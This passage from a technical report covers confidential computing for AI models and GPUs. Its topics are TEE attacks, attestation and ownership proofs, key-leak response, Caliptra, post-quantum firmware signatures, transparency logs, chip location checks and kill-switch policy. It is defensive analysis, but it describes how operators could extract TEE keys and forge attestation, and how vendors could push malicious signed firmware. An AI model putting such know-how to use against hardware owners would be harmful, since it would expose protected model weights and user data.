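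The researchers reply that many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator, but chip makers rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware. Their example is BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month. They showed that a malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

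The chip makers did disclose the limit, and their products still block a much more common attacker, the intruder or employee who has root but can't enter the server room. But the company operating the server controls both the kernel and the building. If it is willing to open the server, a promise that "the operator can't read your data" is false on these CPUs.

In its white paper, NVIDIA promises protection against interposers on memory and PCIe. Intel and AMD don't promise as much for main memory. Since the confidential VM keeps its keys and data there, customers should rely only on the narrower protection that Intel and AMD promise.

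The Ritual employee's post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as calling it a bad threat model to remove the host from the trust boundary. Glaze sees a more modest purpose for confidential computing, which is to make it technically too expensive to force a cloud provider to hand over customer data.

According to the post, a government could compel both the operator and the CPU maker, and so obtain the encrypted data and the keys, though the post describes part of this as speculative. Its main example, the US national security letter, is a poor one because these letters cover records such as subscriber details, not the contents of a server's memory. A government would need a different legal order, but customers who fear such an order should still consider where their operator and chip maker are based.

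### Keeping attackers away from the server

Physical security now has to provide some of the protection that customers expected from encryption. According to the post, Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. A small GPU provider with a few racks in a shared building rarely has all of these, but it can lock its cages, record every visit and require two people to open a server.

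TEE.fail needs both physical access and control of the kernel, so the operator should avoid giving both to the same employee. Technicians who replace memory don't need root, and administrators with root rarely need to enter the server room. Installing an interposer normally requires shutting down the server. If a server goes offline without explanation and its case sensor detects that the case was opened, someone should inspect the memory slots before the server returns to service.

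Someone could have extracted a server's keys before delivery, whether the server is new or used. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's identity when deploying a machine, using functions such as Intel's SGX Factory Reset. Such a reset can't replace a root seed in a Milan CPU's fuses, which is another reason to avoid second-hand Milan servers for confidential work.

### Proving who holds the machine

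Standard attestation shows that a CPU is genuine, but not whether it is in a guarded data center or a garage. The post gives the example of Google Cloud, which publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential VMs. Someone could run that firmware on their own server and produce a TDX report that looks like Google's. The post says Google was reportedly working on a way to tie reports to its own machines.

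Several methods add evidence of ownership:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Which CPUs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's certificate chain | Microsoft | Intel and AMD | Customers can't fully check Microsoft's software layer |
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider, with a key that AMD certifies | AMD | Apparently only for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner or its delegate | Intel | No direct way to revoke a single endorsement |
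| TEE Anchor | Any organization | Intel, AMD and Arm | Research prototype |
| Proof of Cloud | People who inspect the hardware | Depends on the project | Someone has to verify each CPU |

With Intel's method, the owner signs a statement that ties a platform's identity number to the owner's name, and the verifier looks for the same number in the attestation evidence. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the statement's format. *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel) announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identity numbers, and Intel now also publishes a tool for checking the statements.

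TEE Anchor works in a similar way but covers several manufacturers. An organization issues a certificate for each CPU's permanent identifier, and the verifier compares it with the identifier in the attestation evidence. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX. In an alternative that relies on a separate security chip (the TPM), the chip's report alone takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds. Sakurai had no production Arm hardware and tested the Arm version in an emulator.

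These checks stop an attacker who extracts a key from their own server. The attacker can forge the rest of the report, but the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's CPU, which isn't on the trusted organization's list. The checks don't stop an attacker who can reach a server on the list, a case that Sakurai's threat model excludes.

The lists also cover only CPUs, so a key broker should record the device identity certificate of each approved GPU and the CPU it is paired with. This would prevent someone with a stolen CPU key from simply using a report from a GPU in another server.

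Secrecy largely depends on trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon, although Intel's method would also let smaller hosting companies vouch for their machines. After WireTap and TEE.fail, every affected blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could run a node or began to do so, rather than admitting anyone with a valid report.

### Responding to a leaked key

A stolen attestation key may go unnoticed, because the server keeps working and the forged reports pass. The key broker's log is one place to look. A request from a server that is supposed to be switched off, or requests from the same CPU at two network addresses, would justify stopping all key releases to it. The right response then depends on what leaked:

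| What leaked | What the attacker can do | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An Intel machine's attestation key | Forge reports in that machine's name | Remove the machine from the approved list, inspect it and reset its identity |
| A Milan chip's root seed | Forge reports for any firmware version | Refuse that chip permanently |
| A key from a program's memory | Read or sign whatever that key protects | Replace the key everywhere and encrypt the data again |

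An organization that keeps its own list can act at once. Revocation by the chip maker takes longer, since someone has to report the problem and the maker must then publish the change. Intel's ownership statements can't be revoked individually, so they remain valid until they expire unless the owner revokes the certificate behind them or resets the machine's identity. Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend short periods, and a provider that can issue new statements automatically should make each one valid for weeks instead of years.

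Short-lived secrets limit the damage when nobody notices a theft. Secret Network's nodes all shared one master key, so breaking into one node exposed the whole network. Giving each server its own key, valid for a day, would confine a theft to that server's data and that day's traffic. This works less well for model weights. A copied set stays useful after its decryption key expires, so the owner can only limit how many machines ever receive the weights.

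Sharing the weights with more operators also makes a leak more likely. If each operator has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of a leak with 20 operators is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. However, having more operators makes false results easier to catch, because a single honest operator can reveal that another has returned one. An owner who needs both secrecy and checked answers could keep secret weights with one or two well-guarded operators and use more operators only for models whose weights are already public.

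## Choosing the next hardware root of trust

AMD cannot repair the boot ROM of a Milan CPU it has already sold, and nobody can give that CPU a new root seed. Buyers can influence the boot ROM and root seed only while the vendor is still designing the chip. Anyone negotiating for the next accelerators, or writing rules for them, should ask whether outsiders can inspect the root of trust, whether the vendor can replace its cryptography, who can sign its firmware, and what else the chip's identity will be used to prove.

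### Can outsiders inspect it?

NVIDIA's FSP is closed, so outsiders can't read its ROM code or circuit design. The main open alternative is Caliptra, which Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded in 2022. Anyone can download its circuit design, ROM and firmware.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1, describes two ways to build it into a chip. In subsystem mode, Caliptra controls the boot:

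1. At power-on, Caliptra and a second small processor, the MCU, start from their own ROMs.
2. Another component, typically a BMC, sends Caliptra its firmware.
3. Caliptra's ROM verifies the firmware's signatures, records its hash and starts it.
4. Caliptra verifies a manifest for the rest of the chip, then checks the MCU's firmware and lets it run.
5. The MCU fetches the remaining firmware and asks Caliptra to authorize each image.

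In passive mode, the chip's own ROM starts the boot, and Caliptra provides only measured boot for the rest of the chip, which means it records the other firmware but doesn't block any of it. A vendor could truthfully advertise Caliptra in either mode, so a buyer should ask which one the chip uses. If it is passive, the vendor's ROM needs its own review.

Caliptra derives a series of identities, each from the one before it and some new information:

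| Identity | What goes into it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity | A secret fused into the chip | Never |
| Local device identity | Random values that the owner can burn into two sets of fuses | When the owner burns a new value |
| First firmware identity | The hash of the first mutable code, the owner's key and the debug settings | When any of these change |
| Runtime identity | The hash of the main firmware | With each new version |

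Each identity signs the certificate of the next. The local identity protects against someone who copied the fused secret before delivery, for example at the factory. The owner burns a new random value into the chip when it arrives, so the person who copied the secret can't calculate the keys that depend on that value. But Caliptra has room for only two of these values, and a second-hand buyer may find both already in use. These values also don't help against an attacker who can read the fuses later.

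The latest Caliptra version listed in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* is 2.1, from October 2025, and work on 2.2 is under way. There appears to be no public list of accelerators that ship with Caliptra, and no public document shows it in an NVIDIA GPU. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported early on that the project's founders planned to put it in all their data-center chips. Saarinen's *Why 'Adams Bridge' Leaks* (2025) states that commercial data-center chips already contain version 1.0, but names none. A buyer should ask which version the exact product contains.

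Size is not a good reason to leave Caliptra out of a GPU. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key storage. At roughly four transistors per gate, that is fewer than 7 million transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

An open design lets outside researchers look for flaws. Saarinen, for example, examined Adams Bridge, the part of Caliptra that calculates post-quantum signatures, for physical signals that reveal its secrets. Other researchers had earlier attacked an unprotected version. Caliptra 2.1 includes a newer version with countermeasures, and its designers found no simple leakage in up to a million measurements.

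The published design doesn't prove what a factory put in the chip. The specification leaves manufacturing and physical protection to the chip maker. It doesn't cover attacks that open the chip's package, and it recommends, but doesn't require, countermeasures against attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or measure its power use.

### Reviews and proofs of closed firmware

A vendor that won't publish its code can still have an outside firm review it. The Open Compute Project, in which data-center companies share hardware designs, runs a program for this called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). The vendor hires an approved security firm and gives it the source code, and the firm publishes a short signed report that includes the hash of the firmware it examined. Caliptra goes through these reviews too, and specialist firms check parts of its hardware design mathematically.

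The buyer should compare the hash in the report with the hash of the installed firmware, because a review of version 1.6 doesn't cover a flaw introduced in 1.7. The buyer should also check the review's scope, because a review of a GPU's updatable firmware may not have covered its boot ROM, which can't be patched.

Proof can go further than review for some kinds of mistake. SPARK, a programming language based on Ada, has tools that can prove a program never reads past the end of an array or produces a number too large to store. Such a proof covers every possible input, including those that nobody thought to test.

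Suppose a boot program receives a size *n* from the host and copies *n* bytes to position *p* in a region of *R* bytes. The copy is safe only if *p* + *n* ≤ *R*, but an attacker might choose *n* so large that the sum overflows and wraps around to a small number. If *p* is known to be at most *R*, the programmer can instead check that *n* ≤ *R* − *p*, which can't overflow. SPARK's tools can't complete the proof until the code includes a check like this.

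NVIDIA began trying SPARK in 2018, according to AdaCore, which sells the tools, and has since used it for boot ROM code and for code that authenticates GPU firmware. Outsiders can't check the SPARK proofs without the code, and NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published which parts of the FSP they cover.

A proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. At the DEF CON security conference in 2021, NVIDIA's Adam Zabrocki and Alex Tereshkin described an attack on a chip that ran SPARK code. They found no useful flaw in the code, but the processor's specification didn't define the starting value of the register that holds the address the chip jumps to after an error. They exploited that gap by causing a fault at the right moment.

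| Evidence | Who can examine the design or code | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's public design | Anyone | The manufactured chip, and the vendor's additions |
| A S.A.F.E. report | A firm the vendor pays | Anything outside the review's scope, and later versions |
| A SPARK proof | The vendor, unless it shares the code | Rules that nobody wrote down, and hardware faults |

It is reasonable to demand that the vendor of a closed root provide a list of the properties it has proved and a S.A.F.E. review that includes the ROM.

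### Can the vendor replace its cryptography?

Unlike a web browser, a boot ROM can't get a new signature algorithm in an update. The fuses that hold the reference keys or hashes are just as permanent. If a GPU ships in 2028 and gets security updates for 11 years, as NVIDIA plans for the V100, the signature algorithm in its ROM has to resist forgery until 2039.

The driver's request to the FSP contains a 3,072-bit RSA key. The best known attack on such a key with ordinary computers takes around 2¹²⁸ steps, which gives it a strength of about 128 bits, the minimum Caliptra's designers accept. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could factor the key's modulus, calculate NVIDIA's private key from the public one, and sign firmware for every GPU that trusts that key. Revoking the key would not help if the GPU could only replace it with another RSA key.

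Encryption needs to be replaced sooner than signatures, because someone can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later. A forged signature is useful only while some device still accepts it, so vendors have until the first practical attack to replace signatures, if their hardware allows it.

It isn't clear how much of the GPU's check NVIDIA could update. If the FSP's replaceable firmware verifies the FMC, NVIDIA could add a new algorithm to that firmware. The ROM would still check the firmware with the old algorithm, so an attacker who could forge the old signature could replace the firmware, including the new check. NVIDIA has not published which algorithm the ROM uses. The message format would also have to change, because it only has room for a 384-byte signature.

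Hash-based signatures are one of two kinds that can replace RSA here. They rely only on the strength of a hash function *H*. To sign a number *d* from 0 to 15, the signer starts with a secret *x*, hashes it 15 times, and publishes the result, *H*¹⁵(*x*), as the public key. The signature is *H*ᵈ(*x*), which is *x* hashed *d* times. The verifier hashes the signature another 15 − *d* times and checks that the result equals the public key.

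Anyone could hash the signature of a 5 once more to get the signature of a 6. The signer therefore also signs a checksum, the sum of 15 − *d* over all the numbers *d*. Raising any number lowers the checksum, and a forger would have to reverse the hash to sign the lower checksum.

A 256-bit hash of a firmware image splits into 64 numbers of four bits, and the checksum needs three more. At 32 bytes each, the 67 values take 2,144 bytes. Each secret is safe for only one signature, so a scheme such as LMS combines many one-time public keys in a tree of hashes. A tree with 15 levels allows 32,768 (2¹⁵) signatures, and the single 32-byte value at the top easily fits in fuses.

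Reusing a one-time key is dangerous because two signatures made with it reveal more of each chain, and a forger may be able to combine them. A vendor could reuse a key by accident if it restored its signing system from an old backup. But a vendor signs firmware rarely and in one place, so it can keep track of used keys more easily than a web server that signs thousands of times a second.

ML-DSA, the other option, has no such limit. Its public key consists of a large matrix *A* and a vector *t* = *As* + *e*, where the secrets *s* and *e* contain only small numbers. Leaving out some details, the signer works like this:

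1. The signer picks a random vector *y* of fairly small numbers and calculates *w* = *Ay*.
2. The signer hashes the message together with a rounded version of *w* to get a challenge *c*.
3. The signer calculates *z* = *y* + *cs*, and starts again if *z* is large enough to reveal something about *s*.
4. The signature is *z* and *c*.

The verifier calculates *Az* − *ct*, which equals *w* − *ce*. Since *ce* is small, rounding it normally gives the same result as rounding *w*, so the verifier can recalculate *c* and check that it matches. Finding *s* from *A* and *t* is a lattice problem (a lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions) that nobody knows how to solve efficiently at these sizes, even with a quantum computer.

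| Method | Public key | Signature | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-3072 | About 384 bytes | 384 bytes | A large quantum computer could break it |
| LMS with a 15-level tree | 56 bytes | 2,668 bytes | The signer must never reuse a one-time key |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Its mathematics has had less testing |

Caliptra 1.1 added hardware that speeds up LMS, and version 2.0 added ML-DSA signatures on its firmware. Each identity certificate now has two signatures, one from ML-DSA-87 and one from an older elliptic-curve method. If the verifier requires both signatures, an attacker has to break both methods to forge a certificate.

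Owners of older chips can't get all of this through an update. CHIPS Alliance lists version 1.2 of the runtime firmware as compatible with 1.0 hardware, but version 2.0 only with 2.0 hardware. The ML-DSA circuit in 2.0 hardware is fixed, so nobody could patch a flaw in it. A buyer should therefore ask for two unrelated algorithms in the ROM, and for fuses that can switch one off.

### What the December 2026 announcements mean for GPUs

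On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA, and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

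The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers the discovery new and valid and says it concerns algorithms now in use. According to Bloomingbit's account of a Financial Times report, the findings do not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, which are shorter than the GPU's keys. There is no public evidence that anyone can now forge GPU firmware.

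The announcement is still a reason to distrust any root with only one algorithm, even if that algorithm is one of the replacements, because attackers could make similar discoveries without telling anyone. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a new attack on some lattice problems, which the two companies describe as unrelated. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-DSA but expected it to improve. Hash-based signatures don't depend on lattices, so they're the more cautious choice for a ROM that nobody can change.

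### Who can sign its firmware?

Even unbreakable signatures leave the buyer dependent on whoever holds the private key. NVIDIA signs the firmware, publishes the reference manifests, and certifies each GPU's identity. NVIDIA (2025) also runs the public service that supplies the certificates. A corrupt insider with enough access, or a government that could compel the company, could use these powers in several ways:

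- Sign firmware that copies decrypted weights, and publish a matching manifest so that the GPU passes attestation.
- Certify a key that belongs to no real GPU, so that a simulated GPU passes.
- Sign firmware that stops the GPU from working.

Someone, usually the operator, still has to install signed firmware. To get the change installed, the vendor could hide it in a release for all customers and have it activate for only one, or the government could compel the operator too.

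The US government has tried to force a company to sign code that weakens the security of its own product. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a San Bernardino shooter's iPhone by signing software that removed the limit on password guesses. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. The courts never settled whether the government could force a company to sign code.

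Dual signing can prevent a vendor from running new firmware without the chip owner's approval. Caliptra requires both the vendor and the owner to sign its firmware, but by default it reads the owner's public key from the firmware image itself. A vendor could therefore supply an image with a different owner key, and the firmware would run, although attestation would reveal the change.

The chip can prevent this if the hash of the owner's key is in its fuses, because Caliptra then rejects firmware without that owner's signature. The specification makes these fuses optional, so buyers should insist on them. They should also ask how to transfer ownership when they sell the chip, and what happens if they lose the key.

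An owner that signs every release without reviewing it gets less protection, but it can still compare its hash with the one the vendor's other customers received. The owner's signature protects only the owner, so if a cloud provider owns the chip, its customers still have to trust that the provider and the vendor won't cooperate against them.

Public logs can help those customers. The vendor adds the hash of every firmware release to a log that allows additions but not deletions, and a key broker rejects any GPU whose firmware hash isn't in the log. A secret build for one target then either fails the check or leaves a permanent public record. The log arranges its entries in a binary tree, so proving that an entry is present in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

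As with the log for Meta's Private Processing, an entry doesn't reveal what the code does, so a malicious release can be in the log for months before anyone studies it. Customers also have to make sure that everyone sees the same log, for example by having independent parties compare copies.

No such log appears to exist yet for GPU firmware. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed an October conference talk from Microsoft and KonaSense that proposes one for BMC firmware, building on the S.A.F.E. reports. Each software package would get its own entry, and the server could prove at boot which packages it had loaded. The same program included a method from Google and AMD for operators and tenants to install their own identity certificates on hardware. They would then depend less on the vendor's certificates, though the vendor would still sign the firmware.

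### Should the same identity prove where a GPU is?

A GPU that can prove its identity to a model owner can also prove it to a government trying to locate the GPU. US export rules bar China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but smugglers route them through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times finding that $1 billion of NVIDIA chips reached China in three months. The US agency that enforces the rules has few staff and can't inspect every data center.

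In a delay-based location check, a server at a known place sends the GPU a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to return. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the GPU is at most 150*t* km away.

Suppose a GPU is supposed to be in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer in 10 milliseconds. The GPU must be within 1,500 km of the server, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away. The operator can delay the answer to make the GPU seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

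Networks and signing also add delay. If the GPU needs 50 milliseconds to sign, an answer that would otherwise take 10 milliseconds takes 60, which proves only that the GPU is within 9,000 km. The server can subtract the signing time only if the GPU's minimum signing time is known. A chip designed for location checks should therefore answer quickly and predictably.

The location check also fails if someone extracts the GPU's key, because a computer in Malaysia could then respond in place of a GPU in China. Smugglers can work on the chip for as long as they like and have a strong financial motive. If location checks and attestation use the same key, a smuggler who extracts it to evade export controls can also forge attestation reports to confidential-computing customers.

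A better design derives separate keys from the chip's secret *s*:

*k*₁ = *F*(*s*, "location") and *k*₂ = *F*(*s*, "attestation", *m*)

As with NVIDIA's attestation keys, *F* is a one-way function and *m* is the firmware's hash, so someone who learns *k*₁ can't calculate *k*₂. A leak of *s* would still expose both keys. Separate keys also make it harder for the location servers' operator to link a GPU to the customers who verify it.

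### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA's current tool, Fleet Intelligence, works without new hardware. An open-source program on each server sends data such as temperatures, errors and configuration to NVIDIA's cloud, but can't change the server's settings. According to NVIDIA's May 2026 announcement of general availability, the tool supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin but checks attestation only on the last two. Its data on a Hopper GPU therefore comes without signed proof of which GPU it describes.

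The software estimates location partly from the network delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the estimate is about as accurate as locating a device by its IP address, which often identifies the country but not the building.

The service was voluntary at first. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, NVIDIA then required it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*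 (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no timetable and did not explain how locations would be checked during audits.

When the tool was voluntary, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. The new rule makes it harder for legitimate neoclouds to refuse. But a shell company that resells GPUs and disappears will not install the software, and NVIDIA can notice the missing GPUs only if it compares the software's reports with a list of what it sold. NVIDIA also plans physical inspections, which could catch a GPU that was never enrolled.

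### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would legally require some form of tracking. As of early December 2026, it is close to becoming law. Eastland reported on December 4, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure.

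Reports differ on what the act would require. In March 2026, after a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, citing a House committee that supports the bill, listed location verification as a requirement. According to Eastland's more recent account, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, which may explain the difference.

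Buyers could rely on software and inspections for inventory monitoring, but may need faster signing in the next chips for reliable location tracking. NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, but doesn't show that it works against an operator who wants to cheat.

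### The kill-switch dispute

Some proposals go beyond location and would let someone disable a GPU remotely or limit its use. The GPU could, for example, need a license that expires unless it is renewed. With 30-day licenses, a smuggled GPU would stop working within a month, but a month-long outage of the licensing service would also stop every legitimate GPU. Shorter licenses would stop smuggled GPUs sooner but leave less time to repair an outage.

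NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects such controls. The company argues that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit, and that one failure could disable GPUs in hospitals and air-traffic systems. It cites the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to read them. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and users distrusted it because it gave the government access.

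Foreign buyers already have that suspicion. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that one exists.

The argument about a single point of failure is strong against remote switches but weak against location checks, since a system that can only report a position can't turn anything off. A thief with the key to a remote switch could stop every GPU it controls within minutes, and Lapsus$ has already stolen signing keys from NVIDIA. NVIDIA already has some of the power it warns about. It could sign firmware that disables a GPU, or revoke the GPU's certificate, after which a key broker that checks for revocation would stop sending the GPU secrets. Unlike a remote switch, these steps work only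 if an operator installs the firmware or a customer checks the certificate.

Much of the dispute is about who controls the kill switch. NVIDIA accepts optional features that the user controls, such as remote wiping of a lost phone. OpenAI's hardware chief asks for kill switches in AI clusters, and an operator could build one whose key only the operator holds, perhaps split between two people. It could shut down a compromised cluster without giving NVIDIA or a government that power, but it would not stop a smuggler who owns the hardware.

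A regulator that wants to stop smuggling should start with location checks and inspections, which do much less damage when they fail than a remote off switch does. If it later requires the switch, each command should need signatures from at least two independent organizations and apply to only one named GPU, so that a single stolen key can't shut down a whole fleet.
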